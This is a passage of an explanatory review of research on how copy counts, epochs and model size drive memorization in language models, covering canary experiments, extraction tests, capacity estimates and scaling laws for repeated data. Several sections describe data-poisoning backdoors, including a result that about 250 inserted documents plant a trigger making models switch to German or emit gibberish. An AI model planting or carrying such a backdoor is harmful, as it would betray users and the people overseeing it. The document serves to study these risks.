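# How data repetition and epoch count shape memorization of rare behaviours and backdoors

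## What counts as memorization, an exposure and a backdoor?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it writes by choosing one word after another from those probabilities. Developers train the model by automatically adjusting it to predict a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual shape of a recipe or a court judgment. But it may also be able to recite a paragraph of its training data, or react in a peculiar way to one odd phrase. Researchers call the retention of such particulars memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists repetition in the training data and the size of the model among the main drivers of memorization.

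Texts and behaviours vary widely in how often they appear during training. A forum post may appear once in a training run, and a famous line more than a thousand times. An attacker can insert a few hundred documents that teach a hidden reaction, while developers may have only a handful of examples of a refusal they want the model to learn. How much the model retains depends on the number of copies, the number of passes over the data, the size of the model and the size of the corpus, and these quantities are easy to confuse.

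### From text to parameters

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Small research models have around a hundred million parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions. In training, a program feeds the model a batch of text and checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token at every position. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token given one in twenty has a loss of 3.0. The program then calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves them all slightly. This is one gradient update. Each update changes the same parameters as every other batch rather than storing the text separately,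 so later training can weaken what the model retained from a text.

OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters, illustrates the scale of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's pretraining, the long first stage on general text, ran over 4 trillion tokens. Mid-training then covered 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates of about 2.1 million tokens each, so a thousand-token document makes up roughly one two-thousandth of a single update. Post-training, the last stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of data.

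The standard reference point for how much text a model of a given size should be trained on comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that developers with a fixed computing budget should double the training tokens whenever they double the parameters. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers now call a model with that ratio Chinchilla-optimal. Many experiments on memorization and poisoning use this ratio because it takes little compute. Later models are trained on far more text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, put OLMo-7B at 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount and Meta's Llama 3 70B at more than ten times. A text in such a run is trained alongside far more other text per parameter than it would be in the typical experiment.

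### Copies, epochs and shares

The simplest reason a model is trained on the same text repeatedly is that the web contains many copies of it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact matches for sentences in two public training corpora, OLMo-mix and the Pile. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* occurred about a hundred times in OLMo-mix and about ten times in the Pile. A sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories occurred five times in OLMo-mix and fourteen times in the Pile. Twelve famous lines had a median of 1,192 copies in OLMo-mix. These counts are minimums, because an exact search misses reprints with a curly quotation mark or a different line break.

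Developers also add repetition during training. They may run through the whole dataset more than once, with each full pass called an epoch, or sample a small source more heavily than its size warrants because they think it valuable. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) mixed documents about invented events into ordinary web text so that fiction made up 5% of the training examples on average. Because this share was fixed, each document in a small set was repeated more often than each document in a large set.

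An exposure is one occasion on which training updates the model on a given text. Within one run, the number of exposures is the number of copies multiplied by the number of epochs. Adding epochs increases the number of exposures but doesn't change the text's share of the training data, because the rest of the corpus is repeated too. For example, suppose a corpus holds a million documents of equal length, and ten of them are copies of one press release. One epoch gives ten exposures and four epochs give 40, but the press release makes up one in 100,000 documents either way. In general, *c* copies of a text of length *l*, in a corpus of total length *T*, give *c × e* exposures over *e* epochs and a share of (*c × l × e*) / (*T × e*) = (*c × l*) / *T*.

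| Training run | Exposures | Share of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies in 1 million documents, one epoch | 10 | 0.001% |
| 10 copies in 1 million documents, four epochs | 40 | 0.001% |
| 40 copies in 1 million documents, one epoch | 40 | 0.004% |
| 40 copies in 4 million documents, one epoch | 40 | 0.001% |

Four epochs over the small corpus and one epoch over the large corpus give the same values for both numbers, but the runs differ because the four-epoch run also repeats every other document.

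Experiments differ in which of these quantities they hold constant. For the family of open models in *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same 79.9 million tokens of passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The number of copies stayed the same, but the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise every model size they trained. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion.

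Other designs change count and share together. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained one model for a single epoch on a full dataset and another for two epochs on half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. They then measured how well a statistical test could tell training texts from other texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The score was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. Each text in the half-sized dataset had both twice the exposures and twice the share, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

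### Recitation, loss and test scores

In the strictest test of memorization, researchers give the model the beginning of a training text and check whether it produces the rest word for word. If it does, they have extracted the text. Wei and colleagues supplied the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared the model's next 100 with the original. Looser tests accept near matches. Hayes and colleagues used a graded measure, the number of attempts needed to extract the text at least once with a given probability.

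Loss is a more sensitive measure of memorization. The loss gap is how much better a model predicts a text it trained on than a comparable text it did not train on. Comparable texts are hard to find because some sentences are easier to predict than others, whether or not they were in the training data. As a control, Nik Khah used the same sentence with one word swapped for a near-synonym, and the model's loss was about 0.4 nats per token lower on the original. The gap was the same, within noise, for sentences with one copy in the training data and sentences with a hundred, so it reflected the novelist's more fitting choice of word rather than memorization.

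To deal with this problem, Banaei and colleagues matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which member of each pair went into OLMo 2's mid-training data. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's own run, which otherwise used the same data. On 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, one exposure lowered the loss by 0.0221 nats per token relative to the partner left out, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The included document showed the larger improvement in 85.4% of pairs. The average effect is clear, but it is nearly useless for identifying a single document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, the test caught 3.8% of those included. The pairing was also essential, because scientific papers that were in neither run became easier to predict by 0.0421 nats per token, more than a paper gained from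 its own inclusion (0.0232). This was apparently because the altered run contained many other scientific papers.

The accuracy gap is a more tangible measure for test questions. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions from seven standard benchmarks into training data, held out 10,000 others, and compared the scores. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49.2% of the held-out questions and 64.8% of those that appeared four times in its training data, a gap of 15.6 percentage points. The model did not have to write anything. The researchers counted the offered completion with the highest probability under the model as its answer, so a slight preference for the correct completion was enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

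These measures give substantially different results. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found a clear loss gap at four copies, but word-for-word reproduction did not differ from that of untrained passages until 16. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that their test flagged most confidently as training data. The test was right about 713 of them, but they could extract none with any meaningful probability. Even the text that was easiest to extract would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

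To recite 100 tokens, a model has to get every one right, so the probabilities multiply. If training raises the probability of each token from 0.50 to 0.51, the loss gap is 0.02 nats per token, which a careful experiment can detect. The probability of reciting the whole string rises sevenfold but is still about 6 in 10^30.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that successful extraction shows a text was in the training data, but that a text's presence in the training data does not mean anyone can extract it. Even the first inference needs some care, because models can occasionally complete passages that were never in their data, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues note. A statement such as "models memorize after 16 copies" has no definite meaning unless it specifies how memorization is measured.

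### Strings, facts and conditional behaviours

A model can also retain a fact without memorizing the wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues test for this by asking models questions about invented events described only in the training documents. They found that training that produces verbatim memorization can teach facts less well than other training. Models trained on a small set of terse, structured outlines of the events soon predicted the outlines almost perfectly, but their answers to multiple-choice questions improved least. Answers improved more after training on varied documents, such as news articles and blog posts. However, scores also rose on questions about events left out of training altogether, so part of the gain must come from familiarity with the style.

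Hubble supports the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying personal details from the name alone than the model trained on identical copies. Models trained on exact copies can fail to recall a detail outside its original context. In Hubble, the models could complete a person's long ID number after the rest of the biography, but not from the name alone.

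Retaining a conditional behaviour is different from retaining text. The behaviour has the form "if the input contains this, do that", and it has to work on inputs that never occurred in training, so a recitation test would miss it. A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone has planted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* as one that makes a model perform a behaviour an adversary has chosen when an input follows a particular pattern. Poisoning means tampering with the training data, and the pattern, called the trigger, can be a word, a string or a context.

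Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and scored it in three ways. The attack success rate is the fraction of inputs with the trigger on which the model switches. A model that always wrote German would score 100% on this measure, so it has to be read alongside clean accuracy, the fraction of inputs without the trigger on which the model continues normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same fraction for inputs containing a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger, and it shows how precisely the model has learned the condition. For another backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish, they measured how much less predictable the text became when the trigger was present.

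Exposures to a behaviour need to be counted separately from exposures to a particular text. If an attacker inserts 250 different documents and training runs for one epoch, the model has one exposure to each text and 250 exposures to the behaviour. The poison count is 250, and the poison share is the fraction of the training data those documents make up. Exposures to benign behaviours are counted the same way. If a developer teaches a rare kind of refusal with 50 different sample conversations over two epochs, the model has two exposures to each conversation and 100 to the refusal.

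## How does memorization grow with copies and model size?

How fast memorization grows with copies and model size depends on what researchers count. Some well-known results seem to contradict each other because they count different things. The earliest careful measurements used text that researchers had planted.

### Canaries

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) inserted random sequences called canaries, such as "The random number is 281265017", into training data. A model can learn the digits only from its training data. Any of the other billion possible numbers could equally have been the canary, so the unused numbers provide a fair comparison, which is hard to find for natural text.

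The researchers ranked all the candidates by their probability under the trained model. If there are *N* candidates and the planted canary has rank *r*, its score is log2 *N* − log2 *r*. With a billion candidates, the score runs from 0 to about 30, and each extra point means the canary's rank has halved. The researchers named this score "exposure", but "rank score" is a safer name because "exposure" can also mean a training occasion. Their search algorithm always recovered canaries with an estimated score above 33 and never recovered those below 31. The estimate comes from a fitted curve, so it can exceed the true maximum. Lower scores still indicate partial memorization. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same score for codes planted in fine-tuning data because it detects slight effects even when the model never writes out the code.

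A single copy of a canary in the training data was sometimes enough for a model to memorize it. A tiny model with 600,000 parameters, trained on five megabytes of financial news, completely memorized a nine-digit canary that appeared once in the data, although it saw the canary several times because training ran for several epochs. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy made the canary a thousand times more likely than chance, and four copies were enough for full memorization.

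Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, gave a very different result. Carlini and colleagues trained the full model on over a billion word sequences, with canaries inserted between 1 and 10,000 times. They found no measurable memorization of the rarest canaries. Even 10,000 copies produced a score of only 10, which made the canary about a thousand times more likely than a random alternative but still far from recoverable. The researchers attributed this to the large amount of data, which meant the model trained on each canary less often than in a run with many epochs. But the experiments also differed in architecture and in the canaries themselves, so they can't isolate the cause. Training settings also matter, since two models with nearly identical accuracy differed greatly in how strongly they memorized the same canary, and with one group of settings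 nine copies were enough for extraction.

### Log-linear growth in ordinary text

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured memorization of text that was already duplicated in the Pile, a public corpus. The researchers used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on that corpus. Few passages have hundreds of copies, and a random sample would have missed most of them, so the researchers drew 1,000 passages from each narrow band of copy counts, up to about 900 copies. They repeated this for passages of different lengths. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and had it choose the most probable token at each step. A passage counted as extracted if all 50 tokens matched.

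The fraction extracted grew log-linearly with model size, meaning that multiplying the number of parameters by a fixed factor added a fixed amount to the fraction. A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points, so a doubling added just under six. To check that larger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers ran the same test on GPT-2, a model family trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size.

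Memorization also grew log-linearly with the number of copies and the length of the prompt. The largest model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. A model that seems not to have memorized a text may therefore reproduce it when the prompt includes more of the text's beginning.

These percentages come from a sample deliberately chosen to include many duplicates. When Carlini and colleagues sampled the Pile uniformly and used very long prompts, the largest model completed 7% of passages and the smallest 4%. A GPT-2 model that had not trained on the Pile completed 2%.

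The rate at which memorization grows with copies and model size also varies between model families. The researchers repeated the test on T5, a family of models that learns by filling in deleted words. Larger T5 models also memorized more, but a 3-billion-parameter T5 memorized only 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. T5 also memorized more of the passages with 138 to 158 copies than of those with 159 to 196, because the less repeated passages were mostly blank space. Meta's OPT models, trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, showed the same trends but memorized far less. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Either careful curation or a slight change in the data could explain this, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

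### Why another curve rises faster than linearly

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, without prompts from the training data, and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared. They scaled the counts to an amount of output equal in size to the training set. A model that exactly mirrored its data would produce a sequence with ten copies ten times as often as a sequence with one. The real models produced it about 1,000 times as often. The relation is superlinear, meaning that a sequence's frequency in the output grows faster than in proportion to its number of copies. If the relation follows a power law, this result implies that frequency grows with the cube of the copy count.

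Log-linear growth is slower than proportional and superlinear growth is faster, but both results can be right because the studies measured different quantities. Carlini and colleagues plotted the percentage of passages that pass a yes-or-no test, which can't exceed 100. Kandpal and colleagues plotted an expected number of appearances, which depends on the product of many token probabilities and can range over many orders of magnitude.

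Suppose that extra copies raise the probability of every token in a 50-token passage from 0.80 to 0.92. Once the model has begun the passage, its chance of writing the whole thing by random sampling rises roughly a thousandfold, from about 1 in 70,000 (0.80^50) to 1 in 65 (0.92^50). But the correct token was already the most probable one at every position, so a model that always picks the top token would recite the passage both before and after the extra copies, and the yes-or-no measure doesn't change.

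The yes-or-no measure rises only when more passages cross the threshold for recitation, which takes a few copies for some passages and hundreds for others. If as many passages cross between 10 and 100 copies as between 100 and 1,000, the fraction extracted grows by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase, which gives a log-linear curve. Neither group tested this explanation, but it shows the results don't conflict. The prompted curve is more relevant to someone who has the first half of a document and wants the rest, while the unprompted curve is more relevant to accidental leaks.

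Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which of a model's outputs were copied from training data. The best score was 0.90 for heavily duplicated sequences and close to 0.5, which again means chance, for sequences with a single copy. The score near 0.5 slightly understates the risk for single-copy sequences. With a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of new text, the strongest test still caught 10% of them, compared with up to 60% of the heavily duplicated ones.

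### Complexity and rare tokens

Passages with the same number of copies are not equally easy to memorize. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, studied how a text's complexity, measured by intrinsic dimension, affects memorization in GPT-Neo. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions a text's tokens occupy in the numerical space a language model uses to represent them. A passage from a website's privacy policy scored about 2, and a travel writer's description of a lakeside town scored about 9.

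Models of every size memorized complex text less often than simple text when passages had fewer than ten copies. Between 10 and 100 copies, this difference shrank for large models and slightly reversed for the smallest. Above 100 copies, complexity hardly mattered because memorization had levelled off and depended mainly on the number of copies and model size.

Arnold counted only exact copies, which is a weakness. Privacy policies are full of stock phrases, so a passage with three exact copies may have thousands of near-copies in the corpus. Some of the apparent advantage of simple text could come from this uncounted repetition.

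An exact copy count can greatly understate how much training supports a given string. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) took 1,000 sequences that OLMo 2 1B could recite, many of them software licences and other boilerplate, removed every exact copy from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed 74.4% of the sequences word for word.

In the same training run, on 210 billion tokens, Bordt and Pawelczyk ran a canary experiment. They appended unusual tokens to short dialogues, included each dialogue 1, 4 or 16 times, and measured how well a statistical test could distinguish them from dialogues the model had never trained on. When the added token was rare in the training data, going from 1 copy to 16 only doubled the measured risk. Canaries made of random tokens, or of tokens the model considered unlikely in that position, leaked clearly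 only at 16 copies.

This doubling is not directly comparable to the thousandfold increase that Kandpal and colleagues found for ten copies, because the two results use different measures. Rare-token canaries were already somewhat detectable after one copy, and a detection score has a ceiling, which limits the ratio. A canary that starts out undetectable can show a much larger ratio while leaking less at every copy count, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the starting level.

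### How much can a model hold?

Larger models memorize more partly because they have more capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured that capacity by training small models, with up to 20 million parameters, on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which works out to 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. As the number of strings grew, the total memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

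One model trained by Morris and colleagues had 6.86 million parameters and a measured capacity of 25.1 million bits under ideal conditions, enough for about 35,700 complete strings. Training lasted a million updates with 2,048 strings in each, so each string in a dataset of that size would have appeared over 57,000 times. When they spread the same amount of training over 8 million strings, each appeared about 256 times. One model then stored only 1.98 million bits, compared with about 3.6 million when it trained on fewer strings.

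Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar dependence for facts. They trained models with up to half a billion parameters on biographies of invented people, which included details such as birth date, university and employer. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times, often in new wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit per parameter for models trained on each fact 100 times.

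Each biography contains 47.6 bits, excluding names. After 1,000 exposures to each biography, a model with 100 million parameters could store 2 bits per parameter, or 4.2 million biographies. After 100 exposures to each, it could store 1 bit per parameter, or 2.1 million biographies. Storing twice as many biographies therefore takes 20 times as many exposures in total (4.2 billion rather than 210 million).

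Capacity limits what a model can retain on average. The loss gap that Banaei and colleagues found after a single exposure is about 0.03 bits per token. If OLMo 2 1B had kept that much about each of its 4 trillion pretraining tokens, and the documents were unrelated, it would have stored over 100 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of this size can hold only a few billion, so it must forget most of this information or never store it.

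But capacity doesn't predict whether a model will memorize any single rare text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model could hold about five million of Morris and colleagues' random strings, so it has room for one more text. The 600,000-parameter model memorized its canary after one copy, while Smart Compose, with millions of parameters, showed no memorization of its rarest canaries. Memorization depends on whether training moves the parameters far enough towards reproducing the text and whether later updates undo the change.

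Allen-Zhu and Li showed that the surrounding data can greatly affect how much useful knowledge a model stores, which the capacity formula alone does not account for. They kept the number of exposures to each useful biography at 100 but added seven times as much text about a huge number of other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. The useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20. When the added text repeatedly covered the same thousand people instead, there was no loss. With the varied text, putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two.

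### Does good learning require memorizing what appears once?

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that classifiers, which assign labels such as "bird" or "bus" to images or texts, must memorize some kinds of data to be accurate. A classifier has memorized an example's label if it gets the label right when the example is in the training data and would probably get it wrong otherwise.

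Feldman models each class as a mixture of many types, such as different bird species photographed from different angles. A few types are common, and a long tail of others is rare. In a dataset of *n* examples, many types appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of around 1 in *n* and will probably appear again in a test, while others are so much rarer that they almost never will. With only one example of each, the learner can't tell them apart. If it ignores them all, it fails on the types that recur, so it can only do well on those by memorizing the much rarer ones too.

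Under the theorem, a learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus *τ* times the number of once-seen examples it gets wrong. *τ* is the average true frequency of a type that appeared exactly once, so it measures how often each such mistake will recur. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, with the frequency of the *i*-th most common type proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type, and a learner that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

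The result assumes that rare types make up a substantial part of the data; *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, gives 5–10% as an example. The result also assumes that the learner can't work out a rare example's label from the rest of the data, that learning this label helps with other examples of the same type, and that labels are right more often than not. The theorem only sets a minimum error for learners that skip rare examples. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee success for learners that memorize them.

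*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) provides experimental support from images. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared those that had trained on a given picture with those that had not. About 32% of the training pictures showed substantial memorization. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing an equal number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test pictures, about 2.6% of the test set, for which accuracy depended heavily on a single training picture. The test picture and its training picture usually looked alike.

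Language models, by contrast, seem to rarely memorize text that appears once, as Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2022. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text and found that, once the dataset was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen passages.

This doesn't refute Feldman, because a label contains much less information than a passage. Picking one of ImageNet's thousand categories takes about 10 bits, while one of Morris and colleagues' random strings contains 704 bits. A language model could learn something useful from a text it trained on once, such as which of two answers is more plausible, without being able to reproduce a sentence of it. The small but measurable loss gap after one exposure to a document is consistent with this, though it doesn't show that what the model retained improves its answers elsewhere.

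The theorem describes what a learner loses by not memorizing rare texts, but it doesn't predict that language models will memorize them. If language meets Feldman's assumptions, a model that retains almost nothing from text it saw once loses accuracy on rare topics. None of these studies measured that loss for a large language model. The image experiments can't substitute for that measurement, partly because image classifiers typically train for dozens of epochs. A picture that appears once in the dataset is therefore seen dozens of times, while much of the text in a language model's pretraining data is seen only once.

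## Is another epoch the same as another copy?

A model can train on a text ten times through ten copies in one epoch or one copy in ten epochs. Ten copies raise the text's share of the data about tenfold, while ten epochs leave its share unchanged but take ten times as many updates.

### Spacing, learning rate and batches

The mid-training run of OLMo 2 1B was a single pass of 23,852 updates. If it were repeated for ten epochs, a text with one copy would return every 23,852 updates on average. Reshuffling between epochs would make the intervals uneven, but each epoch would contain the text exactly once. If ten copies were instead scattered at random through a single epoch, neighbouring copies would be about 2,200 updates apart on average, and the closest two about 240.

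Longer gaps between repetitions of a text could help or hurt memorization. They give training on other data more time to weaken what the model retained. But a partly forgotten text has a higher loss when it appears again, so it tends to change the parameters more.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, usually rises briefly at the start of a run and then falls towards zero. With multiple epochs, an example appears once in each stage of this schedule, while randomly placed copies can cluster in one stage. An early exposure changes the parameters more, but it also leaves more training that can undo the change. *Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, found that book passages inserted during the first 9 trillion tokens seemed more strongly memorized than those inserted during the next 3 trillion. This is only weak evidence that timing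 matters, because the training method suppresses memorization and recall stayed near its baseline at every exposure count.

Copies can also land in the same batch. This would almost never happen with ten copies in the OLMo run, but with a thousand, about 21 pairs would share an update. Two copies in one batch contribute to a single update with double weight, whereas in separate updates the model has already learned from one copy when it reaches the other. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that billion-parameter models memorized more text verbatim when trained with larger batches, mainly text with more than 32 exposures. For a fixed amount of data, larger batches mean fewer updates, so the number of exposures doesn't determine recall by itself.

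### The declining value of a repeated token

Most research on epochs measures held-out loss, which is the loss on text the model did not train on. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, always repeating the entire dataset and reshuffling it after each epoch. They wanted to know how much fresh text a repeated token is worth. Their answer replaces the total number of training tokens with a smaller "effective" number:

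*D′* = *U* + *U* × *k* × (1 − exp(−*R*/*k*))

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of epochs after the first, and *k* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16. The predicted loss is *E* + *A*/*N′*^*α* + *B*/*D′*^*β*, where *N′* discounts surplus parameters in a similar way and the other letters are fitted constants.

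For the largest model, four epochs on 44 billion tokens gave a loss only 0.5% higher than one epoch on 178 billion. The common rule that four epochs are nearly as good as new data comes from this result. But the loss the formula predicts can only level off with more epochs, so the formula can't describe repetition that makes a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that the formula underestimated the loss of failing runs, such as those with 44 epochs.

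In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) treat repeated tokens as fully fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting, which is learning the training texts at the expense of performance on new text. The simplest form of the penalty is *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*, where *P* is a fitted constant, *R* is the number of repetitions, *N* is the number of parameters and *U* is the amount of unique data. The penalty grows with every extra epoch, and it grows faster for a model that is large relative to its unique data.

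Lovelace and colleagues tested the rival formulas by training the models each one recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two compute budgets, the 2023 formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, and a fuller version of the new formula gave one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. The larger model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 17.73, compared with 19.34 for the smaller one. Lovelace and colleagues also found that Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more epochs because the 2023 formula borrowed constants fitted to another laboratory's runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, the disagreement disappeared.

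*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

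They also compared runs on repeated text with equally long runs on fresh text. The extra loss from repetition was about 0.0203 × *z*^1.07 bits per byte, where *z* is *R* × *N*/*U*, the same ratio as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. For a Chinchilla-optimal run with four epochs, *z* is about 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte. If the same run instead made 16 passes over a quarter as much unique text, *z* would be 12 and the extra loss would be about 0.29 bits per byte.

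The point where repetition stops helping depends on the amount of unique text per parameter. With a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong found the lowest held-out loss after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, but after fewer than four for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique data along with the model, the best number of epochs stayed near four for general web text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports a compatible result, based on linear regression theory and experiments with language models.

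Unique text is harder to count than these formulas suggest. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, they respond to translations and other texts with the same meaning more as they would to exact copies. A large model may therefore have less unique data than a token count suggests.

Training settings can also move the limit. Weight decay continually shrinks the parameters, which discourages overfitting. Chai and Xiong used none. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the standard value cut their penalty by about 70%, though it made single-epoch training slightly worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the best weight decay for scarce data is 30 times standard practice.

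Better data can also compensate for repetition. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that ten epochs on the best-rated tenth of a web dataset beat one epoch on the whole, provided they increased weight decay. For a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained for ten epochs, doubling the weight decay raised the average benchmark score from 0.489 to 0.523. One epoch on fresh text of the same quality still scored higher, at 0.550.

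### Repeating a small part many times

Uneven repetition can do much more damage. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, typically with 90% from text that appeared once and 10% from a small subset repeated many times. When the subset was 0.1% of the training data and appeared about 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed nearly as badly as one with 340 million.

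The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. A large subset repeated a few times did little harm, and so did a tiny subset repeated a huge number of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that at intermediate counts the model can memorize the subset, but doing so uses much of its capacity. They also found that overall loss captured only part of the harm. With 3% repeated data, the worst repeat count reduced effective model size by at most 15%, measured by overall loss. The same models did as badly as ordinary models a third their size on a test of copying a paragraph that already appeared several times in the prompt.

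All these models trained on the same number of tokens, so the small ones trained for far longer than usual relative to their size. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) scaled training length with model size, again fixed the repeated share at 10%, and still found the peak. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 344 million parameters did worst when 4.5 million tokens appeared about 155 times each, and it ended no better than a run without repetition that used 67% of the compute. For a model a tenth the size, the worst case was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens.

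These numbers cast doubt on at least the simple capacity explanation. At this model's loss of about 3 nats per token, storing 4.5 million tokens exactly takes roughly 20 million bits. That is under 2% of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, and about 6% at the one bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 100 exposures. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced a similar peak in linear regression with duplicated examples, so the cause may be a general trade-off between fitting repeated examples and predicting new ones.

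Repeating a whole dataset evenly is clearly less harmful than repeating a small subset many times. In Muennighoff and colleagues' four-epoch run, three quarters of the training tokens were repeats, and the loss rose by 0.5%. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' runs, only a tenth of the tokens went to the repeated subset, yet the loss rose by 1.0 to 4.2% at the worst repeat counts. The models in the two studies differ too much in size for an exact comparison.

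At low repeat counts, the difference is slight. Chai and Xiong trained one set of models in which half of the training tokens came from a subset that appeared twice, and another in which a third came from a smaller subset that appeared four times. Both sets of models had the same amount of unique text and the same number of extra exposures. Concentrating the repeats raised the loss by only 0.004 bits per byte.

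Natural duplicates are harder to interpret because people tend to copy good texts. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different samples of one web dataset. A sample that kept the natural groups of duplicates scored 34.1 on average across 22 tasks, compared with 44.4 for a random sample with few duplicates. A sample with one copy of each document that appeared at least seven times scored 45.8. A high copy count was a sign of a useful document, but training on all the copies hurt performance.

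### Many epochs in fine-tuning

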